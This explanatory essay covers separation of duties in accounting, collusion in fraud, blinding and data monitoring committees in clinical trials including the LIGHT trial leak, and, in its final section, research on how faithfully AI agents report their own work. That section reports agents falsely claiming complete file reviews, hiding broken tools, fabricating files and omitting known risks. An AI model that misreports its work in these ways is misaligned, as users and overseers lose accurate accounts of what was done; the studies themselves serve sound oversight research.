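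Two keys protect the moment of access, but they say nothing about who writes down what happened afterwards. David Clark and David Wilson dealt with records in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military systems, they argued, mainly controlled who could read a secret, whereas a business cares more about who can change its data. Their model works roughly like this for the printing firm:

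1. Nobody edits the ledger directly. A clerk can change it only by running an approved program, such as one that enters a payment and reduces the cash balance by the same amount.
2. The system keeps a list of which person may run which program on which data. Somebody has to certify that this list keeps incompatible duties apart.
3. Each program writes what it did to a log, to which it can add entries but from which it can't delete them.
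4. Another program tests whether the data are consistent, and where possible people compare the data with the outside world, for example by counting stock.
5. Whoever certifies a program or changes the list may not run that program.

The last rule matters because a clerk who could edit the list of permissions could give herself any she lacked. Clark and Wilson gave the example of a purchase, where one person who controls every step can pay a fictitious company while the books still balance.

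The US standards agency NIST made this separation a routine requirement in control AC-5 of its security catalogue, SP 800-53. An organisation must document which duties it needs to separate and set people's access rights accordingly. NIST adds that staff who manage access should not also manage the audit logs, since they could otherwise grant themselves access and erase the record of it. An AI agent that can edit its own execution log can likewise take an action and erase the record of it.

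A computer can enforce such a list far more consistently than a busy manager can. But the list contains user accounts, so a cashier who borrows the bookkeeper's password can do both jobs without the system detecting it.

### Organisations too small to split the work

Four duties don't strictly need four people, but a charity with one paid bookkeeper can't do much splitting. GAO accepts this. When separation isn't practical, it tells managers to design alternative controls, which accountants call compensating controls, and for small organisations it suggests

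- adding a further level of review for the most important processes
- checking a random selection of transactions against their supporting documents
- counting assets from time to time
- checking the reconciliations that a supervisor has done

At the charity, the treasurer could have the bank send statements straight to her, and each month she could pick ten payments and ask for the invoice behind each. The bookkeeper could still steal, but would not know which payments the treasurer would pick.

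Most of these compensating controls detect wrongdoing after it has happened, whereas a second signature can prevent it. GAO prefers prevention where it is feasible, partly because the money may be gone by the time anybody notices. In the ACFE's cases, 56% of the organisations recovered nothing and only 15% recovered everything. Compensating controls are therefore second best, and a small organisation would do well to at least ensure that whoever keeps the ledger does not control the bank account.

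GAO also says that cost alone is not an acceptable reason to go without controls. Taken literally, this is too strict, because no organisation should hire a second bookkeeper just to protect petty cash, but most of the suggestions on GAO's list take only a few hours a month. Larger organisations sometimes fail to separate these duties even though they can afford to. Graduate School USA's *Strengthening Compliance* describes an audited organisation whose financial system technically met every regulatory requirement, although one employee controlled purchasing, invoice approval and payment.

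### How rare is collusion?

Separating duties works only if the people who hold them don't collude, and the usual hope is that they rarely will. GAO concedes that separation can never be a complete protection, because people may collude and managers may override the controls.

A decent argument for separating the two jobs is that a cashier who wants to steal has to reveal her plan to the bookkeeper before she knows whether the bookkeeper will agree, and she could lose her job if the bookkeeper refuses. An accomplice may also talk later. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the ACFE's study, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

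But the ACFE's figures on collusion are not reassuring.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months |

Almost half of the frauds involved more than one person, and groups of three or more took about six times as much as people who acted alone. The share of frauds involving more than one person ranged from 33% in the United States and Canada to 65% or more in Sub-Saharan Africa and Southern Asia, so a company can't safely assume that a division of duties that works in one office will work as well in another.

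These figures don't measure how often colleagues would collude if they had the chance, and a high share of collusion among frauds is compatible with separation working well. Suppose a hundred employees at different firms would steal if they could do it alone, but only ten of them could find a willing partner. If no firm separates duties, there will be about a hundred thefts, nearly all committed by employees acting alone. If every firm separates them, there will be ten thefts, all involving collusion. Investigators would then report a collusion rate of 100%, even though separation had prevented nine thefts out of ten. The ACFE's cases come from a mixture of firms that separate duties and firms that don't, and in a third of the cases the investigator named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness.

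The figures also don't show why groups cause larger losses. The ACFE suggests it is partly because they can get around controls together. That might be expected to make their frauds last longer, but the median was twelve months whatever the number of people. Groups instead took more each month, about $27,000 for three or more people compared with $4,600 for one. They may have beaten controls that limit how much one person can take. Large schemes may also need more people, or groups may more often include somebody senior.

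The study covers only frauds that somebody detected and investigated, and each investigator described the largest case they had worked on, so small thefts are probably underrepresented. Because undetected frauds are missing, the true share involving collusion could be higher or lower than the study found. A group whose members check each other's work may never be caught, but a group also has more people who might confess or fall out.

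Many of the accomplices were outsiders. Suppliers made up 29% and customers 11%, while other employees made up 48%. Splitting duties inside the printing firm does little against a paper supplier who overcharges and gives the purchasing manager a share. The invoice is genuine and the paper arrives, so the cashier, the bookkeeper and the colleague with the bank statement all do their jobs properly and notice nothing. Wirecard's false confirmations also required a willing outsider.

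All these people had to find each other and agree, but two copies of the same AI model might miss the same error without any agreement.

Organisations can make it harder for people to collude. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random who carries out a step, so that a thief can't know in advance whom to recruit. The experimenters in Gujarat similarly assigned auditors to plants at random. Compulsory holidays also help, because the person who fills in for two weeks is usually not part of any deal.

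## Why are the results of a clinical trial judged and watched by people who do not run it?

The rules for auditors and cashiers guard mainly against people who would gain from a false report or want to hide a mistake. Clinical trials need such protection too, because a drug company can make a lot of money from a favourable result. But trials also withhold some information from honest observers and doctors, because knowing it can change what they see and how they treat patients.

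Suppose a company wants to know whether its new drug prevents heart attacks. As the sponsor, it pays for the trial and is responsible for it. Doctors at forty hospitals, the investigators, enrol 4,000 patients, and a computer randomly assigns each patient to the drug or a placebo, a dummy pill that looks the same. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start. If the drug group then has fewer heart attacks, the drug is the likely reason, as long as everybody treats the two groups alike and counts heart attacks the same way in both. The surest way to ensure this is blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Blinding everyone isn't always possible, because a surgeon knows whether she operated, and patients may recognise a drug by its side effects.

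### Monitors, assessors and committees

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common standards, adopted a new version of its rules for trials, E6(R3), in January 2025. The main part took effect in the European Union that July, according to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) edition, *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the rules as final guidance in September 2025, according to Galio's *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (2026).

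The rules cover monitors, outcome assessors and data monitoring committees, which are easy to confuse because two of the names are so similar.

For the heart drug, monitoring would work roughly as follows.

1. An investigator examines a patient and writes the findings in the patient's file, which is the source record.
2. Someone at the hospital copies the data that the trial needs onto the trial's own form.
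3. A monitor compares the forms with the files, often only for a sample of patients, and concentrates on the data that matter most. The monitor usually works for the sponsor or a contractor, but must have no part in running the trial at that hospital.
4. The monitor tells the investigator about any errors, and the hospital dates and explains each correction.
5. Analysts elsewhere look through the figures from all forty hospitals for missing values, outliers and data that vary less than they should.

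The last step is needed because the same hospital wrote both the file and the form. If a nurse writes 120/80 in both without ever measuring anyone's blood pressure, the records will match. But an analyst might notice that all of that hospital's patients have the same blood pressure, much as the pollution readings in Gujarat clustered just below the legal limit.

The sponsor may also send auditors to check whether the whole process, including the monitoring, follows the rules. EMA tells regulators not to ask for these auditors' reports routinely, to preserve the auditors' independence. Presumably auditors would write less candidly if they expected the regulator to read everything. This is almost the reverse of a company audit, where outsiders are the ones who need the auditor's opinion.

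A monitor can confirm that the file says "heart attack" but does not decide whether the patient had one. In many large trials, an endpoint committee (also called an adjudication committee) makes that decision. The trial's protocol, or plan, defines a heart attack in advance. When an investigator reports a possible one, the hospital sends the committee the evidence, such as blood tests, scans or an autopsy report, without anything that reveals which treatment the patient received. The committee compares the evidence with the definition. Its members should typically be blind to the treatment even if the patients and their doctors are not.

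A data monitoring committee doesn't usually judge individual patients at all. It looks at the results of the whole trial while the trial is still running, and asks whether it is safe and worthwhile to go on. FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) describes the usual procedure:

1. Before anyone sees results by treatment group, the sponsor and the committee agree on a charter, which lays down when the committee meets, who may see which data and how it will handle conflicts of interest.
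2. A statistician, preferably one with no other role in the trial and no ties to the sponsor, prepares the interim results.
3. The sponsor may see an open part of the report, which covers matters such as how many patients have enrolled or dropped out.
4. Only the committee and the statistician see the closed part, which compares the treatment groups.
5. The committee recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial.

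The committee may have as few as three members, usually specialists in the disease and at least one statistician. The FDA advises sponsors to leave out anyone with a serious financial interest in the result or strong views about the treatment. It also recommends against appointing the trial's own investigators, because what they learn on the committee could affect how they recruit and monitor their patients.

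Sponsors generally choose the members of a trial's data monitoring committee and don't have to follow their advice, which limits the committee's independence. Most trials have no such committee. The FDA requires one only for certain emergency research done without the patient's consent, and generally recommends one for controlled trials that compare rates of death or serious illness. Under ICH's rules, sponsors "may consider" one but don't have to set one up.

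The FDA has proposed replacing its 2006 guidance with *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), but in July 2026 it still described this draft as neither final nor in effect. *FDA issues new draft guidance on data monitoring committees* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that the agency wanted to advise sponsors on how to use the committees properly, now that they are no longer used only in trials for serious diseases.

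These committees go back to American heart research in the 1960s. In May 1967, a group of outside advisers formally recommended them to the National Heart Institute in what became known as the Greenberg report. According to the FDA, the advisers thought somebody had to examine the results during a trial to keep the participants safe, but that people closely involved in designing and running it might not be fully objective. They therefore wanted outside experts to examine the results.

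### How an honest assessor can be wrong

Money can distort an assessor's judgment, as it may an auditor's, but an assessor with no financial stake in the drug can also be biased. Many medical outcomes require interpretation, such as whether a wound has healed or whether a patient is less depressed than last month. An assessor who expects the new treatment to work, and knows which patients had it, may unknowingly judge doubtful cases in the treatment's favour.

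A few doubtful cases can distort a trial. Suppose 100 patients with a wound receive a new dressing and 100 receive the old one. A blinded assessor finds that 40 wounds have not healed with the new dressing and 50 have not healed with the old. The odds of not healing are 40 to 60 with the new dressing and 50 to 50 with the old, which gives an odds ratio of 0.67. A second assessor, who knows which patients received which dressing, agrees on 190 of the 200 wounds but moves ten borderline cases in the new group from "not healed" to "healed". The odds ratio becomes 30/70 divided by 50/50, or 0.43, which makes the new dressing look much more effective although the assessors disagreed on only 5% of patients.

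Dividing 0.43 by 0.67 gives 0.64, the ratio of the two odds ratios. A ratio below 1 means the unblinded assessor found a larger benefit.

Assessors who don't know which treatment each patient received also make mistakes, perhaps as many as assessors who do. But they can't systematically favour one group, so their mistakes tend to obscure a real difference between treatments rather than create a false one.

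### When two assessors judge the same patients

In *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (2012), Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues combined 21 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same patients. The outcomes were yes-or-no, and most were fairly subjective. The average ratio was 0.64, the same as in the example, so the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.43 to 0.96, so the size of the bias is very uncertain.

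Their 2013 paper combined 16 trials with outcomes measured on a scale, such as the severity of a symptom. Unblinded assessors found an effect 0.23 standard deviations larger than blinded assessors did, an exaggeration of 68%. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a later review, lists both results and a similar one for outcomes that measure the time until an event, with a ratio of 0.73.

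According to *Blinding in trials of interventional procedures is possible and worthwhile*, the assessors mostly seem to have been too generous to patients who had the new treatment, rather than too harsh on the others.

The bias may be even larger when patients assess themselves. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* cites a review in which patients who knew their treatment reported effects 0.56 standard deviations larger than patients who did not. Patients who know they have had the real treatment might actually feel better, so some of that difference may not be misreporting.

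Comparing a blinded and an unblinded assessor of the same patients is a strong design because the treatment, the hospital and the illness are the same for both. But few researchers use two sets of assessors, and those who do may have chosen outcomes where they already suspected bias. The two assessors may also differ in more than what they know about the treatment, for example if the unblinded one is the treating doctor and the blinded one is a specialist in reading scans.

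### When researchers compare different trials

The evidence on the other side comes mostly from comparing trials with each other. Researchers take a meta-analysis, which pools trials of the same treatment, and check whether the trials with unblinded assessors report larger benefits than those with blinded assessors. They repeat this for many treatments and average the results.

The largest study of this kind, known as MetaBLIND, is *Impact of Blinding on Estimated Treatment Effects in Randomised Clinical Trials*, published by Moustgaard and colleagues in 2020. It covered 142 meta-analyses with 1,153 trials. For outcomes that an observer judged subjectively, the average ratio of estimated treatment effects between trials with unblinded and blinded assessors was 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.19, which shows no clear average effect in either direction. Moustgaard and colleagues also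 found no clear effect from blinding patients or the doctors who treated them, although the estimate for patients was much less precise. They suggested that blinding might matter less than most researchers believe, or that their method might have missed its effect, but they still advised trials to use blinding.

*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pools four older studies of the same type. Their average is also 1.01, but they mix subjective and objective outcomes.

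Chance alone does not easily explain the difference, because MetaBLIND's interval excludes a bias as large as 0.64. There are at least three other explanations:

- Trials that don't blind their assessors may differ in other ways from blinded trials of the same treatment. If they also tend to enrol patients whom the treatment helps less, say, this could cancel out the bias.
- Reports of trials often don't make clear who knew what. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* complains of this in its title. If researchers put some trials in the wrong group, the two groups look more alike than they are.
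- An average can hide bias that runs in both directions. In some of the trials that Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected, the unblinded assessors were actually harsher on the new treatment.

A broader meta-analysis, *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023), includes comparisons both between trials and within them. Across well over a thousand trials, it finds with low certainty that those with unblinded assessors may overestimate benefits. From comparisons within the same trial, it finds with moderate certainty that unblinded assessors probably do. These ratings seem about right, because comparisons within trials are better evidence that the bias exists, while MetaBLIND is a good reason to doubt that it distorts the average trial by a third.

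Bias should be weakest for outcomes that leave nothing to interpret. An assessor who believes in a drug has almost no room to misjudge whether a patient has died, more room to misjudge a heart attack, and a great deal to misjudge pain. Yet Hróbjartsson and colleagues found no clear relation between how subjective an outcome was and how much bias it attracted, and neither did MetaBLIND. The first study had so few trials, and the second so much variation between trials, that this is weak evidence against the idea. It is still sensible to worry more about bias in assessing pain than in recording deaths.

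Blinding may also affect reports of harmful side effects differently from reports of benefits. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms*, a 2024 study, compared 858 trials and found that unblinded assessors had no effect on the harms reported, with a ratio of 1.01 for subjective harms and 0.99 for objective ones. It did find an effect when patients or their doctors knew the treatment. Among trials in which at least one person suffered the harm, the ratio was 0.64 for unblinded patients and 0.68 for unblinded doctors. One possible reason is that an assessor usually learns of a headache only if the patient mentions it.

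### Is a central committee better than the hospital's own doctors?

Endpoint committees are expensive because hospitals have to collect the evidence on every suspected heart attack and send it to specialists, who have to take time to read it. A Cochrane review by Ndounga Diakou and colleagues (2016) examined 47 trials in which both a committee and the doctors on site had judged the same outcomes. On average, it found no difference between the treatment effects estimated from the two sets of judgments.

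*Effect of utilizing either a self-reported questionnaire or administrative data* also found similar estimates of the treatment's effect in a trial of steroids given before birth, whether it used a committee's verdicts or questionnaires and official health records combined. It cites a trial of blood pressure treatment in which using a committee had no apparent effect on the conclusion about strokes.

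This is compatible with the finding that blinding matters, because in most of the 47 trials the doctors on site also did not know which treatment each patient received. The comparison was therefore mainly between blinded assessors on site and blinded assessors on a central committee. If both are equally accurate, moving the decision to a committee gains nothing. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* concludes that central assessors help when they misclassify fewer patients than those on site, but adds that trial designers often don't know which group is more accurate.

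A committee also usually depends on the hospitals to report possible events. It can reject a mistaken report of a heart attack, but it can't find heart attacks that no investigator reported. If unblinded doctors investigate chest pain more thoroughly in the placebo group, even a fully blinded committee will count too many heart attacks there.

This suggests that a trial with a good double blind may not need an endpoint committee, at least for outcomes that hospitals diagnose reliably. Paying for a blinded assessor is much easier to justify when doctors know which treatment a patient received and assessing the outcome takes judgment, although the assessor could be a colleague at the same hospital.

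### The arithmetic of repeated looks

Keeping interim results from the people who run a trial serves another purpose, which has nothing to do with how anyone judges a patient.

Suppose the heart drug does nothing. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance would produce one at least as large in no more than 5% of trials of a useless drug. If the company tests the results once, at the end, it has a 5% chance of a false positive. If it instead tests after every fifth of the data and stops at the first significant result, the chance is higher, because any of the five tests could produce a false positive.

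If the five tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. But each test includes all the data from the earlier ones. Write X₁ to X₅ for the differences between the groups in each fifth of the data, scaled so that each has a standard normal distribution if the drug does nothing. The test at look k uses

Zₖ = (X₁ + … + Xₖ) / √k

and it is significant if Zₖ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The correlation between looks j and k, where j is the earlier, is √(j/k). The fourth and fifth looks therefore have a correlation of 0.89 and will usually agree, while the first and fifth have one of only 0.45. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out the consequences in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969):

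| Equally spaced looks at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

A company that looks five times nearly triples its risk of a false positive, without falsifying anything.

Statisticians can correct for this by making the early tests much stricter. Under the common O'Brien-Fleming rule, the first of five tests counts as significant only if a useless drug would produce a result that strong no more than about five times in a million. The threshold for the last test is about 4%, and the overall risk of a false positive stays at 5%.

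The sponsor could follow the rule itself, but a committee is still needed because the correction works only if people keep to the plan, and it does not stop them from responding in other ways to what they have seen. An investigator who hears that the drug is doing well might steer his sickest patients into the trial, or watch them differently once they are in it. A sponsor who sees fewer strokes but no fewer heart attacks might make strokes the trial's main outcome. Each may sincerely believe that the change is for the better.

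Not knowing the results also gives the organisers more freedom to change the trial's design. Trials can last for years, and new research elsewhere may provide a good reason for a change. The FDA points out that if only the committee has seen the comparison between groups, the organisers can make such a change without anyone suspecting that they did it to help the drug. If the organisers have seen the results, readers have good reason to distrust even a sensible change. The main exception is safety, where the committee may recommend changes because of what it has seen.

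### The LIGHT trial

The LIGHT trial tested whether Contrave, a weight-loss pill that combines naltrexone and bupropion, was safe for the heart. Earlier trials had shown small increases in blood pressure and heart rate. In LIGHT, 266 American centres randomly assigned 8,910 overweight patients to the drug or a placebo (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016, *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events*). The trial was to run until 378 patients had had a heart attack or stroke or had died of heart disease.

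The FDA could approve the drug while the trial continued if the results after a quarter of these events ruled out a doubling of the risk. At the end, the sponsor, Orexigen, would have to rule out an increase of 40%. Only a small team at Orexigen was to see the early results, so that the company could apply for approval. The company and the FDA agreed to keep those results confidential until the trial was over.

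The early results showed 59 events in the placebo group and 35 in the drug group, a 41% reduction in risk. The FDA approved the drug in 2014. TCTMD's *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks* reports that Orexigen then made the results public through a patent that claimed a benefit for the heart and, according to the FDA, also shared them widely inside the company and with business partners.

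By the second analysis, at the halfway point, there had been 102 events in the placebo group and 90 in the drug group. The apparent reduction had shrunk to 12%, well within what chance could produce. Subtracting the counts from the first analysis leaves 43 new events in the placebo group and 55 in the drug group.

A difference as large as the early one would arise in about one in seventy trials of a drug with no effect, judging by its 95% confidence interval. But LIGHT's plan for detecting a benefit did not include a test at that stage, and even at the halfway point it required a result that would arise in only about one in three hundred such trials. The medical news site MDedge reports that the early advantage came almost entirely from a 12-to-1 imbalance in deaths among patients who had already stopped taking the drug, and it is hard to see how the drug could have protected people who weren't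 taking it.

The academic leaders of the trial recommended ending it because of the leak, and the sponsor agreed. Steven Nissen, who led it, told TCTMD that patients might now leave the trial to take the drug, which they could get on prescription, and that doctors would be reluctant to give anyone a placebo. The second worry can't have applied to LIGHT, which had finished enrolling patients in January 2013, before the drug was on sale. The first is serious because if people in the placebo group start taking the drug, the two groups become more alike, and in a safety trial that makes a dangerous drug look safer than it is.

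However, many patients had already stopped taking their pills for other reasons. After a year, only 37.5% of the drug group and 26.3% of the placebo group were still taking them. Harm would have been hard to detect in LIGHT even if Orexigen had leaked nothing, so it is difficult to say how much the leak damaged the trial.

Joshua Sharfstein and Bruce Psaty argued in an editorial that the trial could have continued. They suggested that its leaders should have published the halfway results to correct the impression the company had given. Publishing them would have been a second breach of confidentiality. It might have worked, because patients would have had less reason to switch to a drug that no longer seemed to protect the heart, but it would also have told every investigator how the trial was going. As it was, Nissen and colleagues could rule out a doubling of the risk but not a 40% increase,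 and concluded that only a new trial could settle whether the drug was safe.

The results leaked through the company, not the data monitoring committee. The company had them because the trial's design let the party with the most to gain see them early. Sharfstein proposed that investigators send such results straight to the FDA in future. Nissen pointed out that two diabetes drugs had gone through the same two-step process without trouble.

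## How accurate are AI agents' reports of their own work?

Outside checks are worth paying for only if performers' own reports are often false or leave out something important. This is fairly easy to find out for AI agents, because anyone with access to an agent's execution log can compare it with the agent's report. In Gujarat, by contrast, researchers had to send engineers to measure the chimneys again.

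### Reviews of files that the agent never opened

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test in which an agent reviews a folder of files and writes a one-page brief. The five tasks are finding security risks in a billing service, reviewing a company's server set-up, deciding whether payments software is ready for release, vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's next stretch of work from 519 documents. The agent is told to say how it scoped its review and is not pressured to exaggerate. The tools work, and every commercial model tested could hold all the files for any one task in its working memory at once.

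Smyth and colleagues ran each task 20 times with each of twelve models. Eight were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and four were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Google's model refused three of the tasks, which left 1,140 runs.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
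| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs (about 55% of all runs), they misled the reader, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the unread files. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files in the payments software and said it had read every one, "not a sample". It missed a serious defect in one of the 46 files it hadn't opened.

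An agent's report can mislead by omission even when every statement in it is true. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote, truthfully, that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". But an agent can compile a file without seeing its contents, and Terra didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of the modules.

### How the test decides what an agent read

A program, not a person or a model, determines which files an agent touched. For each file, it lists the lines that appear in no other file, and it counts the file as touched if at least one of those lines reached the agent through a tool. This test is very lenient, because an agent that sees one such line of a 300-line file gets credit for the whole file. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol saw part of all 240 proofs but only 57% of the lines, and reported that it had read every proof. Smyth and colleagues counted this as a complete review. In 17.8% of the runs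 that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines, so a stricter test would probably have found more false claims.

Skipping files doesn't in itself count against an agent, since a targeted search can be a sensible way to review a large folder. One run counts as an honest admission because Opus 5 disclosed that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called a large group of unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

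Sorting the incomplete reviews into admissions, silences and false claims takes some judgment, and Smyth and colleagues used another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to do it. They gave it the agent's report and a list of the files the agent had and hadn't touched. It judged each of the 774 incomplete reviews eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report contained a false claim or just left out that the review was incomplete, which doesn't affect the 80.4%.

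This shows that the judge is consistent, but not that it is accurate, because Smyth and colleagues did not compare its verdicts with human ones. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did compare a model's verdicts with a person's in their study of real programming sessions. Their model had to decide whether anything in an agent's log supported a given claim. On a sample of 99 claims, it found support for 67%, while a person who read the same logs found support for only 36%. Because of this gap, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from the model's overall count, in which 35.3% of claims lacked support. The model in OverclaimBench had a much easier job because it received a finished list of untouched files and didn't have to search a log. Its verdicts therefore deserve more trust, but having people check a hundred of them would have been an easy precaution.

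### Missed defects

Smyth and colleagues also planted one to four defects in each folder. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of these defects, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%.

The agents missed defects mainly because they hadn't read everything, not because of their false claims. They reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines that revealed it, and 2% of the time when they hadn't. Agents that admitted to gaps missed even more of the defects (76.8%), partly because many of their runs were proof reviews, where the defects were hardest to spot. But when an agent admits to gaps, the person receiving its report knows that parts of the folder still need a review, unlike someone who receives a false claim.

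A second experiment, with six of the models, tested whether agents do better when they hand parts of the work to subagents, which are other agents working for them. Smyth and colleagues required this in 600 runs and forbade it in another 600. When agents had to delegate, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of them that misled the reader rose from 81% to 94%. Smyth and colleagues conclude that subagents do not improve honesty, which is fair as a description of the incomplete reviews. But delegation helped users, who can't tell in advance which reviews are incomplete, because misleading reports fell from 46% of all reviews to just over 30%.

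The 80.4% figure describes long, tedious reviews, where claiming to have finished is much easier than finishing, and should not be read as a rate for agents' work in general. It comes from only five tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the folders large and scattered the defects partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

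### False and unsupported claims in real work

Yang and colleagues looked at ordinary programming instead. They sampled reports, at most one per session, from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers had agreed to share. One author compared each report with the log of the work before it, and another verified the result. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

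An unfaithful claim can be false or merely unsupported. For example, an agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, when the log shows that the directory contained 10. In another session, an agent was trying to find out why an app played no sound. A subagent suggested that one component might not be passing on the audio, and the agent then told the user as a fact that it didn't. The log neither isolates that component as the cause nor rules it out, so the agent may have been right, but it didn't have adequate grounds for the claim.

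The PCAOB judges audits similarly, by the evidence behind the opinion. When Yang and colleagues apply this standard, they don't call a claim unfaithful merely because the agent ran no test, and they leave the claim unresolved if they can't settle it from the available records.

They studied the kinds of unfaithful claim in a different set of cases, where a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. Of 339 such claims, 69.3% overstated the success of the work. One agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests that all passed and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong place, so the change the user had asked for had not arrived. The share may be different among the 435 reports, because users find out that a program doesn't work by running it but may never find out that an explanation was wrong. Overstated success is therefore probably overrepresented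 among challenged claims.

Yang and colleagues say that the 37.24% figure describes only their sample, not the whole collection. The developers in SWE-chat are also early adopters working on public projects, and sessions whose results they threw away may be missing.

The same team built a detector, FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and compare each with the log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the researchers gave the same model the log and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. One of FaithDetector's false alarms concerned a file that an installation command normally creates. The file was absent before the command ran and the command succeeded, but the detector required separate confirmation that the file existed.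 Yang and colleagues warn that their own annotations may share some of the detector's errors, so its real accuracy may be lower than these figures suggest.

### When a tool is broken

Agents in OverclaimBench could have finished the work. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents tasks that they could not complete as instructed, and checked whether they said so. The 200 tasks were of five types, and the researchers ran them with 11 models:

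- The agent has to answer a question from a file, but the tool for reading files is broken. On average, agents gave an answer without mentioning this in 62.5% of cases.
- The file opens, but doesn't contain the answer. Agents didn't mention this in 76% of cases.
- The file won't open, but another file with a similar name will. Agents silently used the other file in 54% of cases.
- The agent has to download a document and then work with it, but has no tool for downloading. Agents didn't report this in 72% of cases, and in 22% they wrote a file themselves and passed it off as the download.
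- The document to download doesn't exist. Agents didn't report the failure in 61% of cases, and in 45% they made up the file.

The same model could do well on one type and badly on another. GPT-5 reported every missing document in the last type, but in 62.5% of cases of the first type it gave an answer without mentioning the broken tool. GPT-5 was also the judge.

Some of these instructions left the agent little room to report a problem, for example because they demanded a choice from a list of options. When Guo and colleagues dropped such demands for three of the models, the share of failures that stayed hidden fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. Telling the same three models not to guess and to report anything unusual also lowered the share, from 64–83% to 25–50%. Both changes only require rewording the instructions, so anyone who delegates work to an agent should probably make them. But many failures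 stayed hidden even after an explicit request to report them. These models are now at least a year old, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current agents.

### True reports that leave things out

A report can also mislead by what it omits. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents work on 37 programming tasks and generated 4,799 questions about the work, such as what had failed and which risks remained. A model scored 52.0% on these questions when it read only the agent's reports and the user's instructions, and 92.7% when it could read the full record. The gap was still 35 points at the end of the 30 tasks where the repairs passed hidden tests, so failed work alone does not explain it.

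In one task, the agent noticed that its change could make a website crash for some users who changed their password and then visited from another device, but it left this out of its reports. The agents scored 93.6% when Xu and colleagues asked them the questions directly, so this agent would quite likely have mentioned the risk if asked. But a user who doesn't know about the risk has no reason to ask.

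Many facts in a log are of no use to a supervisor, which makes the overall gap hard to interpret. Xu and colleagues therefore had two models pick, from a sample of 200 questions, the ones that mattered for supervision. On the questions both models picked, the gap was 36 points, so agents were leaving out more than trivia. Xu and colleagues did not have people check the models' choices.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked whether an agent's report follows what it did or what it had planned to do. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types, such as reading, editing and running a command. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits. It then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps appear in the plan in the same order, so the report's match with the plan is 1. Only the edit appears in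 the log, so its match with the log is 0.5. The difference, 0.5, measures how much more closely the report matches the plan than the log.

Across 2,327 sessions the median difference was zero, so reports did not generally lean towards the plan. They did lean that way when agents departed from their plans, and more so the further they departed, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this pattern follows from how the difference is calculated. If the log contains the whole plan in order, every step of the report that matches the plan also matches the log, and the difference can't be above zero. When an agent abandoned much of its plan, the difference was typically positive. The calculation doesn't guarantee this, so there is probably a real effect. Its size is hard to judge because reports make so few claims and the categories are broad. For example, an agent that searches through test files and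 then says it ran the tests would match its log, since both count as running a command.

### What users complain about

Another approach is to study users' objections. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a model to search 20,574 real sessions for moments when a developer objected to what an agent had done. They found 16,118 such episodes. The agent had misreported its work in 22.58% of them, or about 3,640, which is an average of about one for every six sessions.

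This count leaves out false reports that nobody noticed and those that a developer fixed without comment. Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of the problems over time, but problems as a whole became less common, so this doesn't show that agents misreport more often than before.

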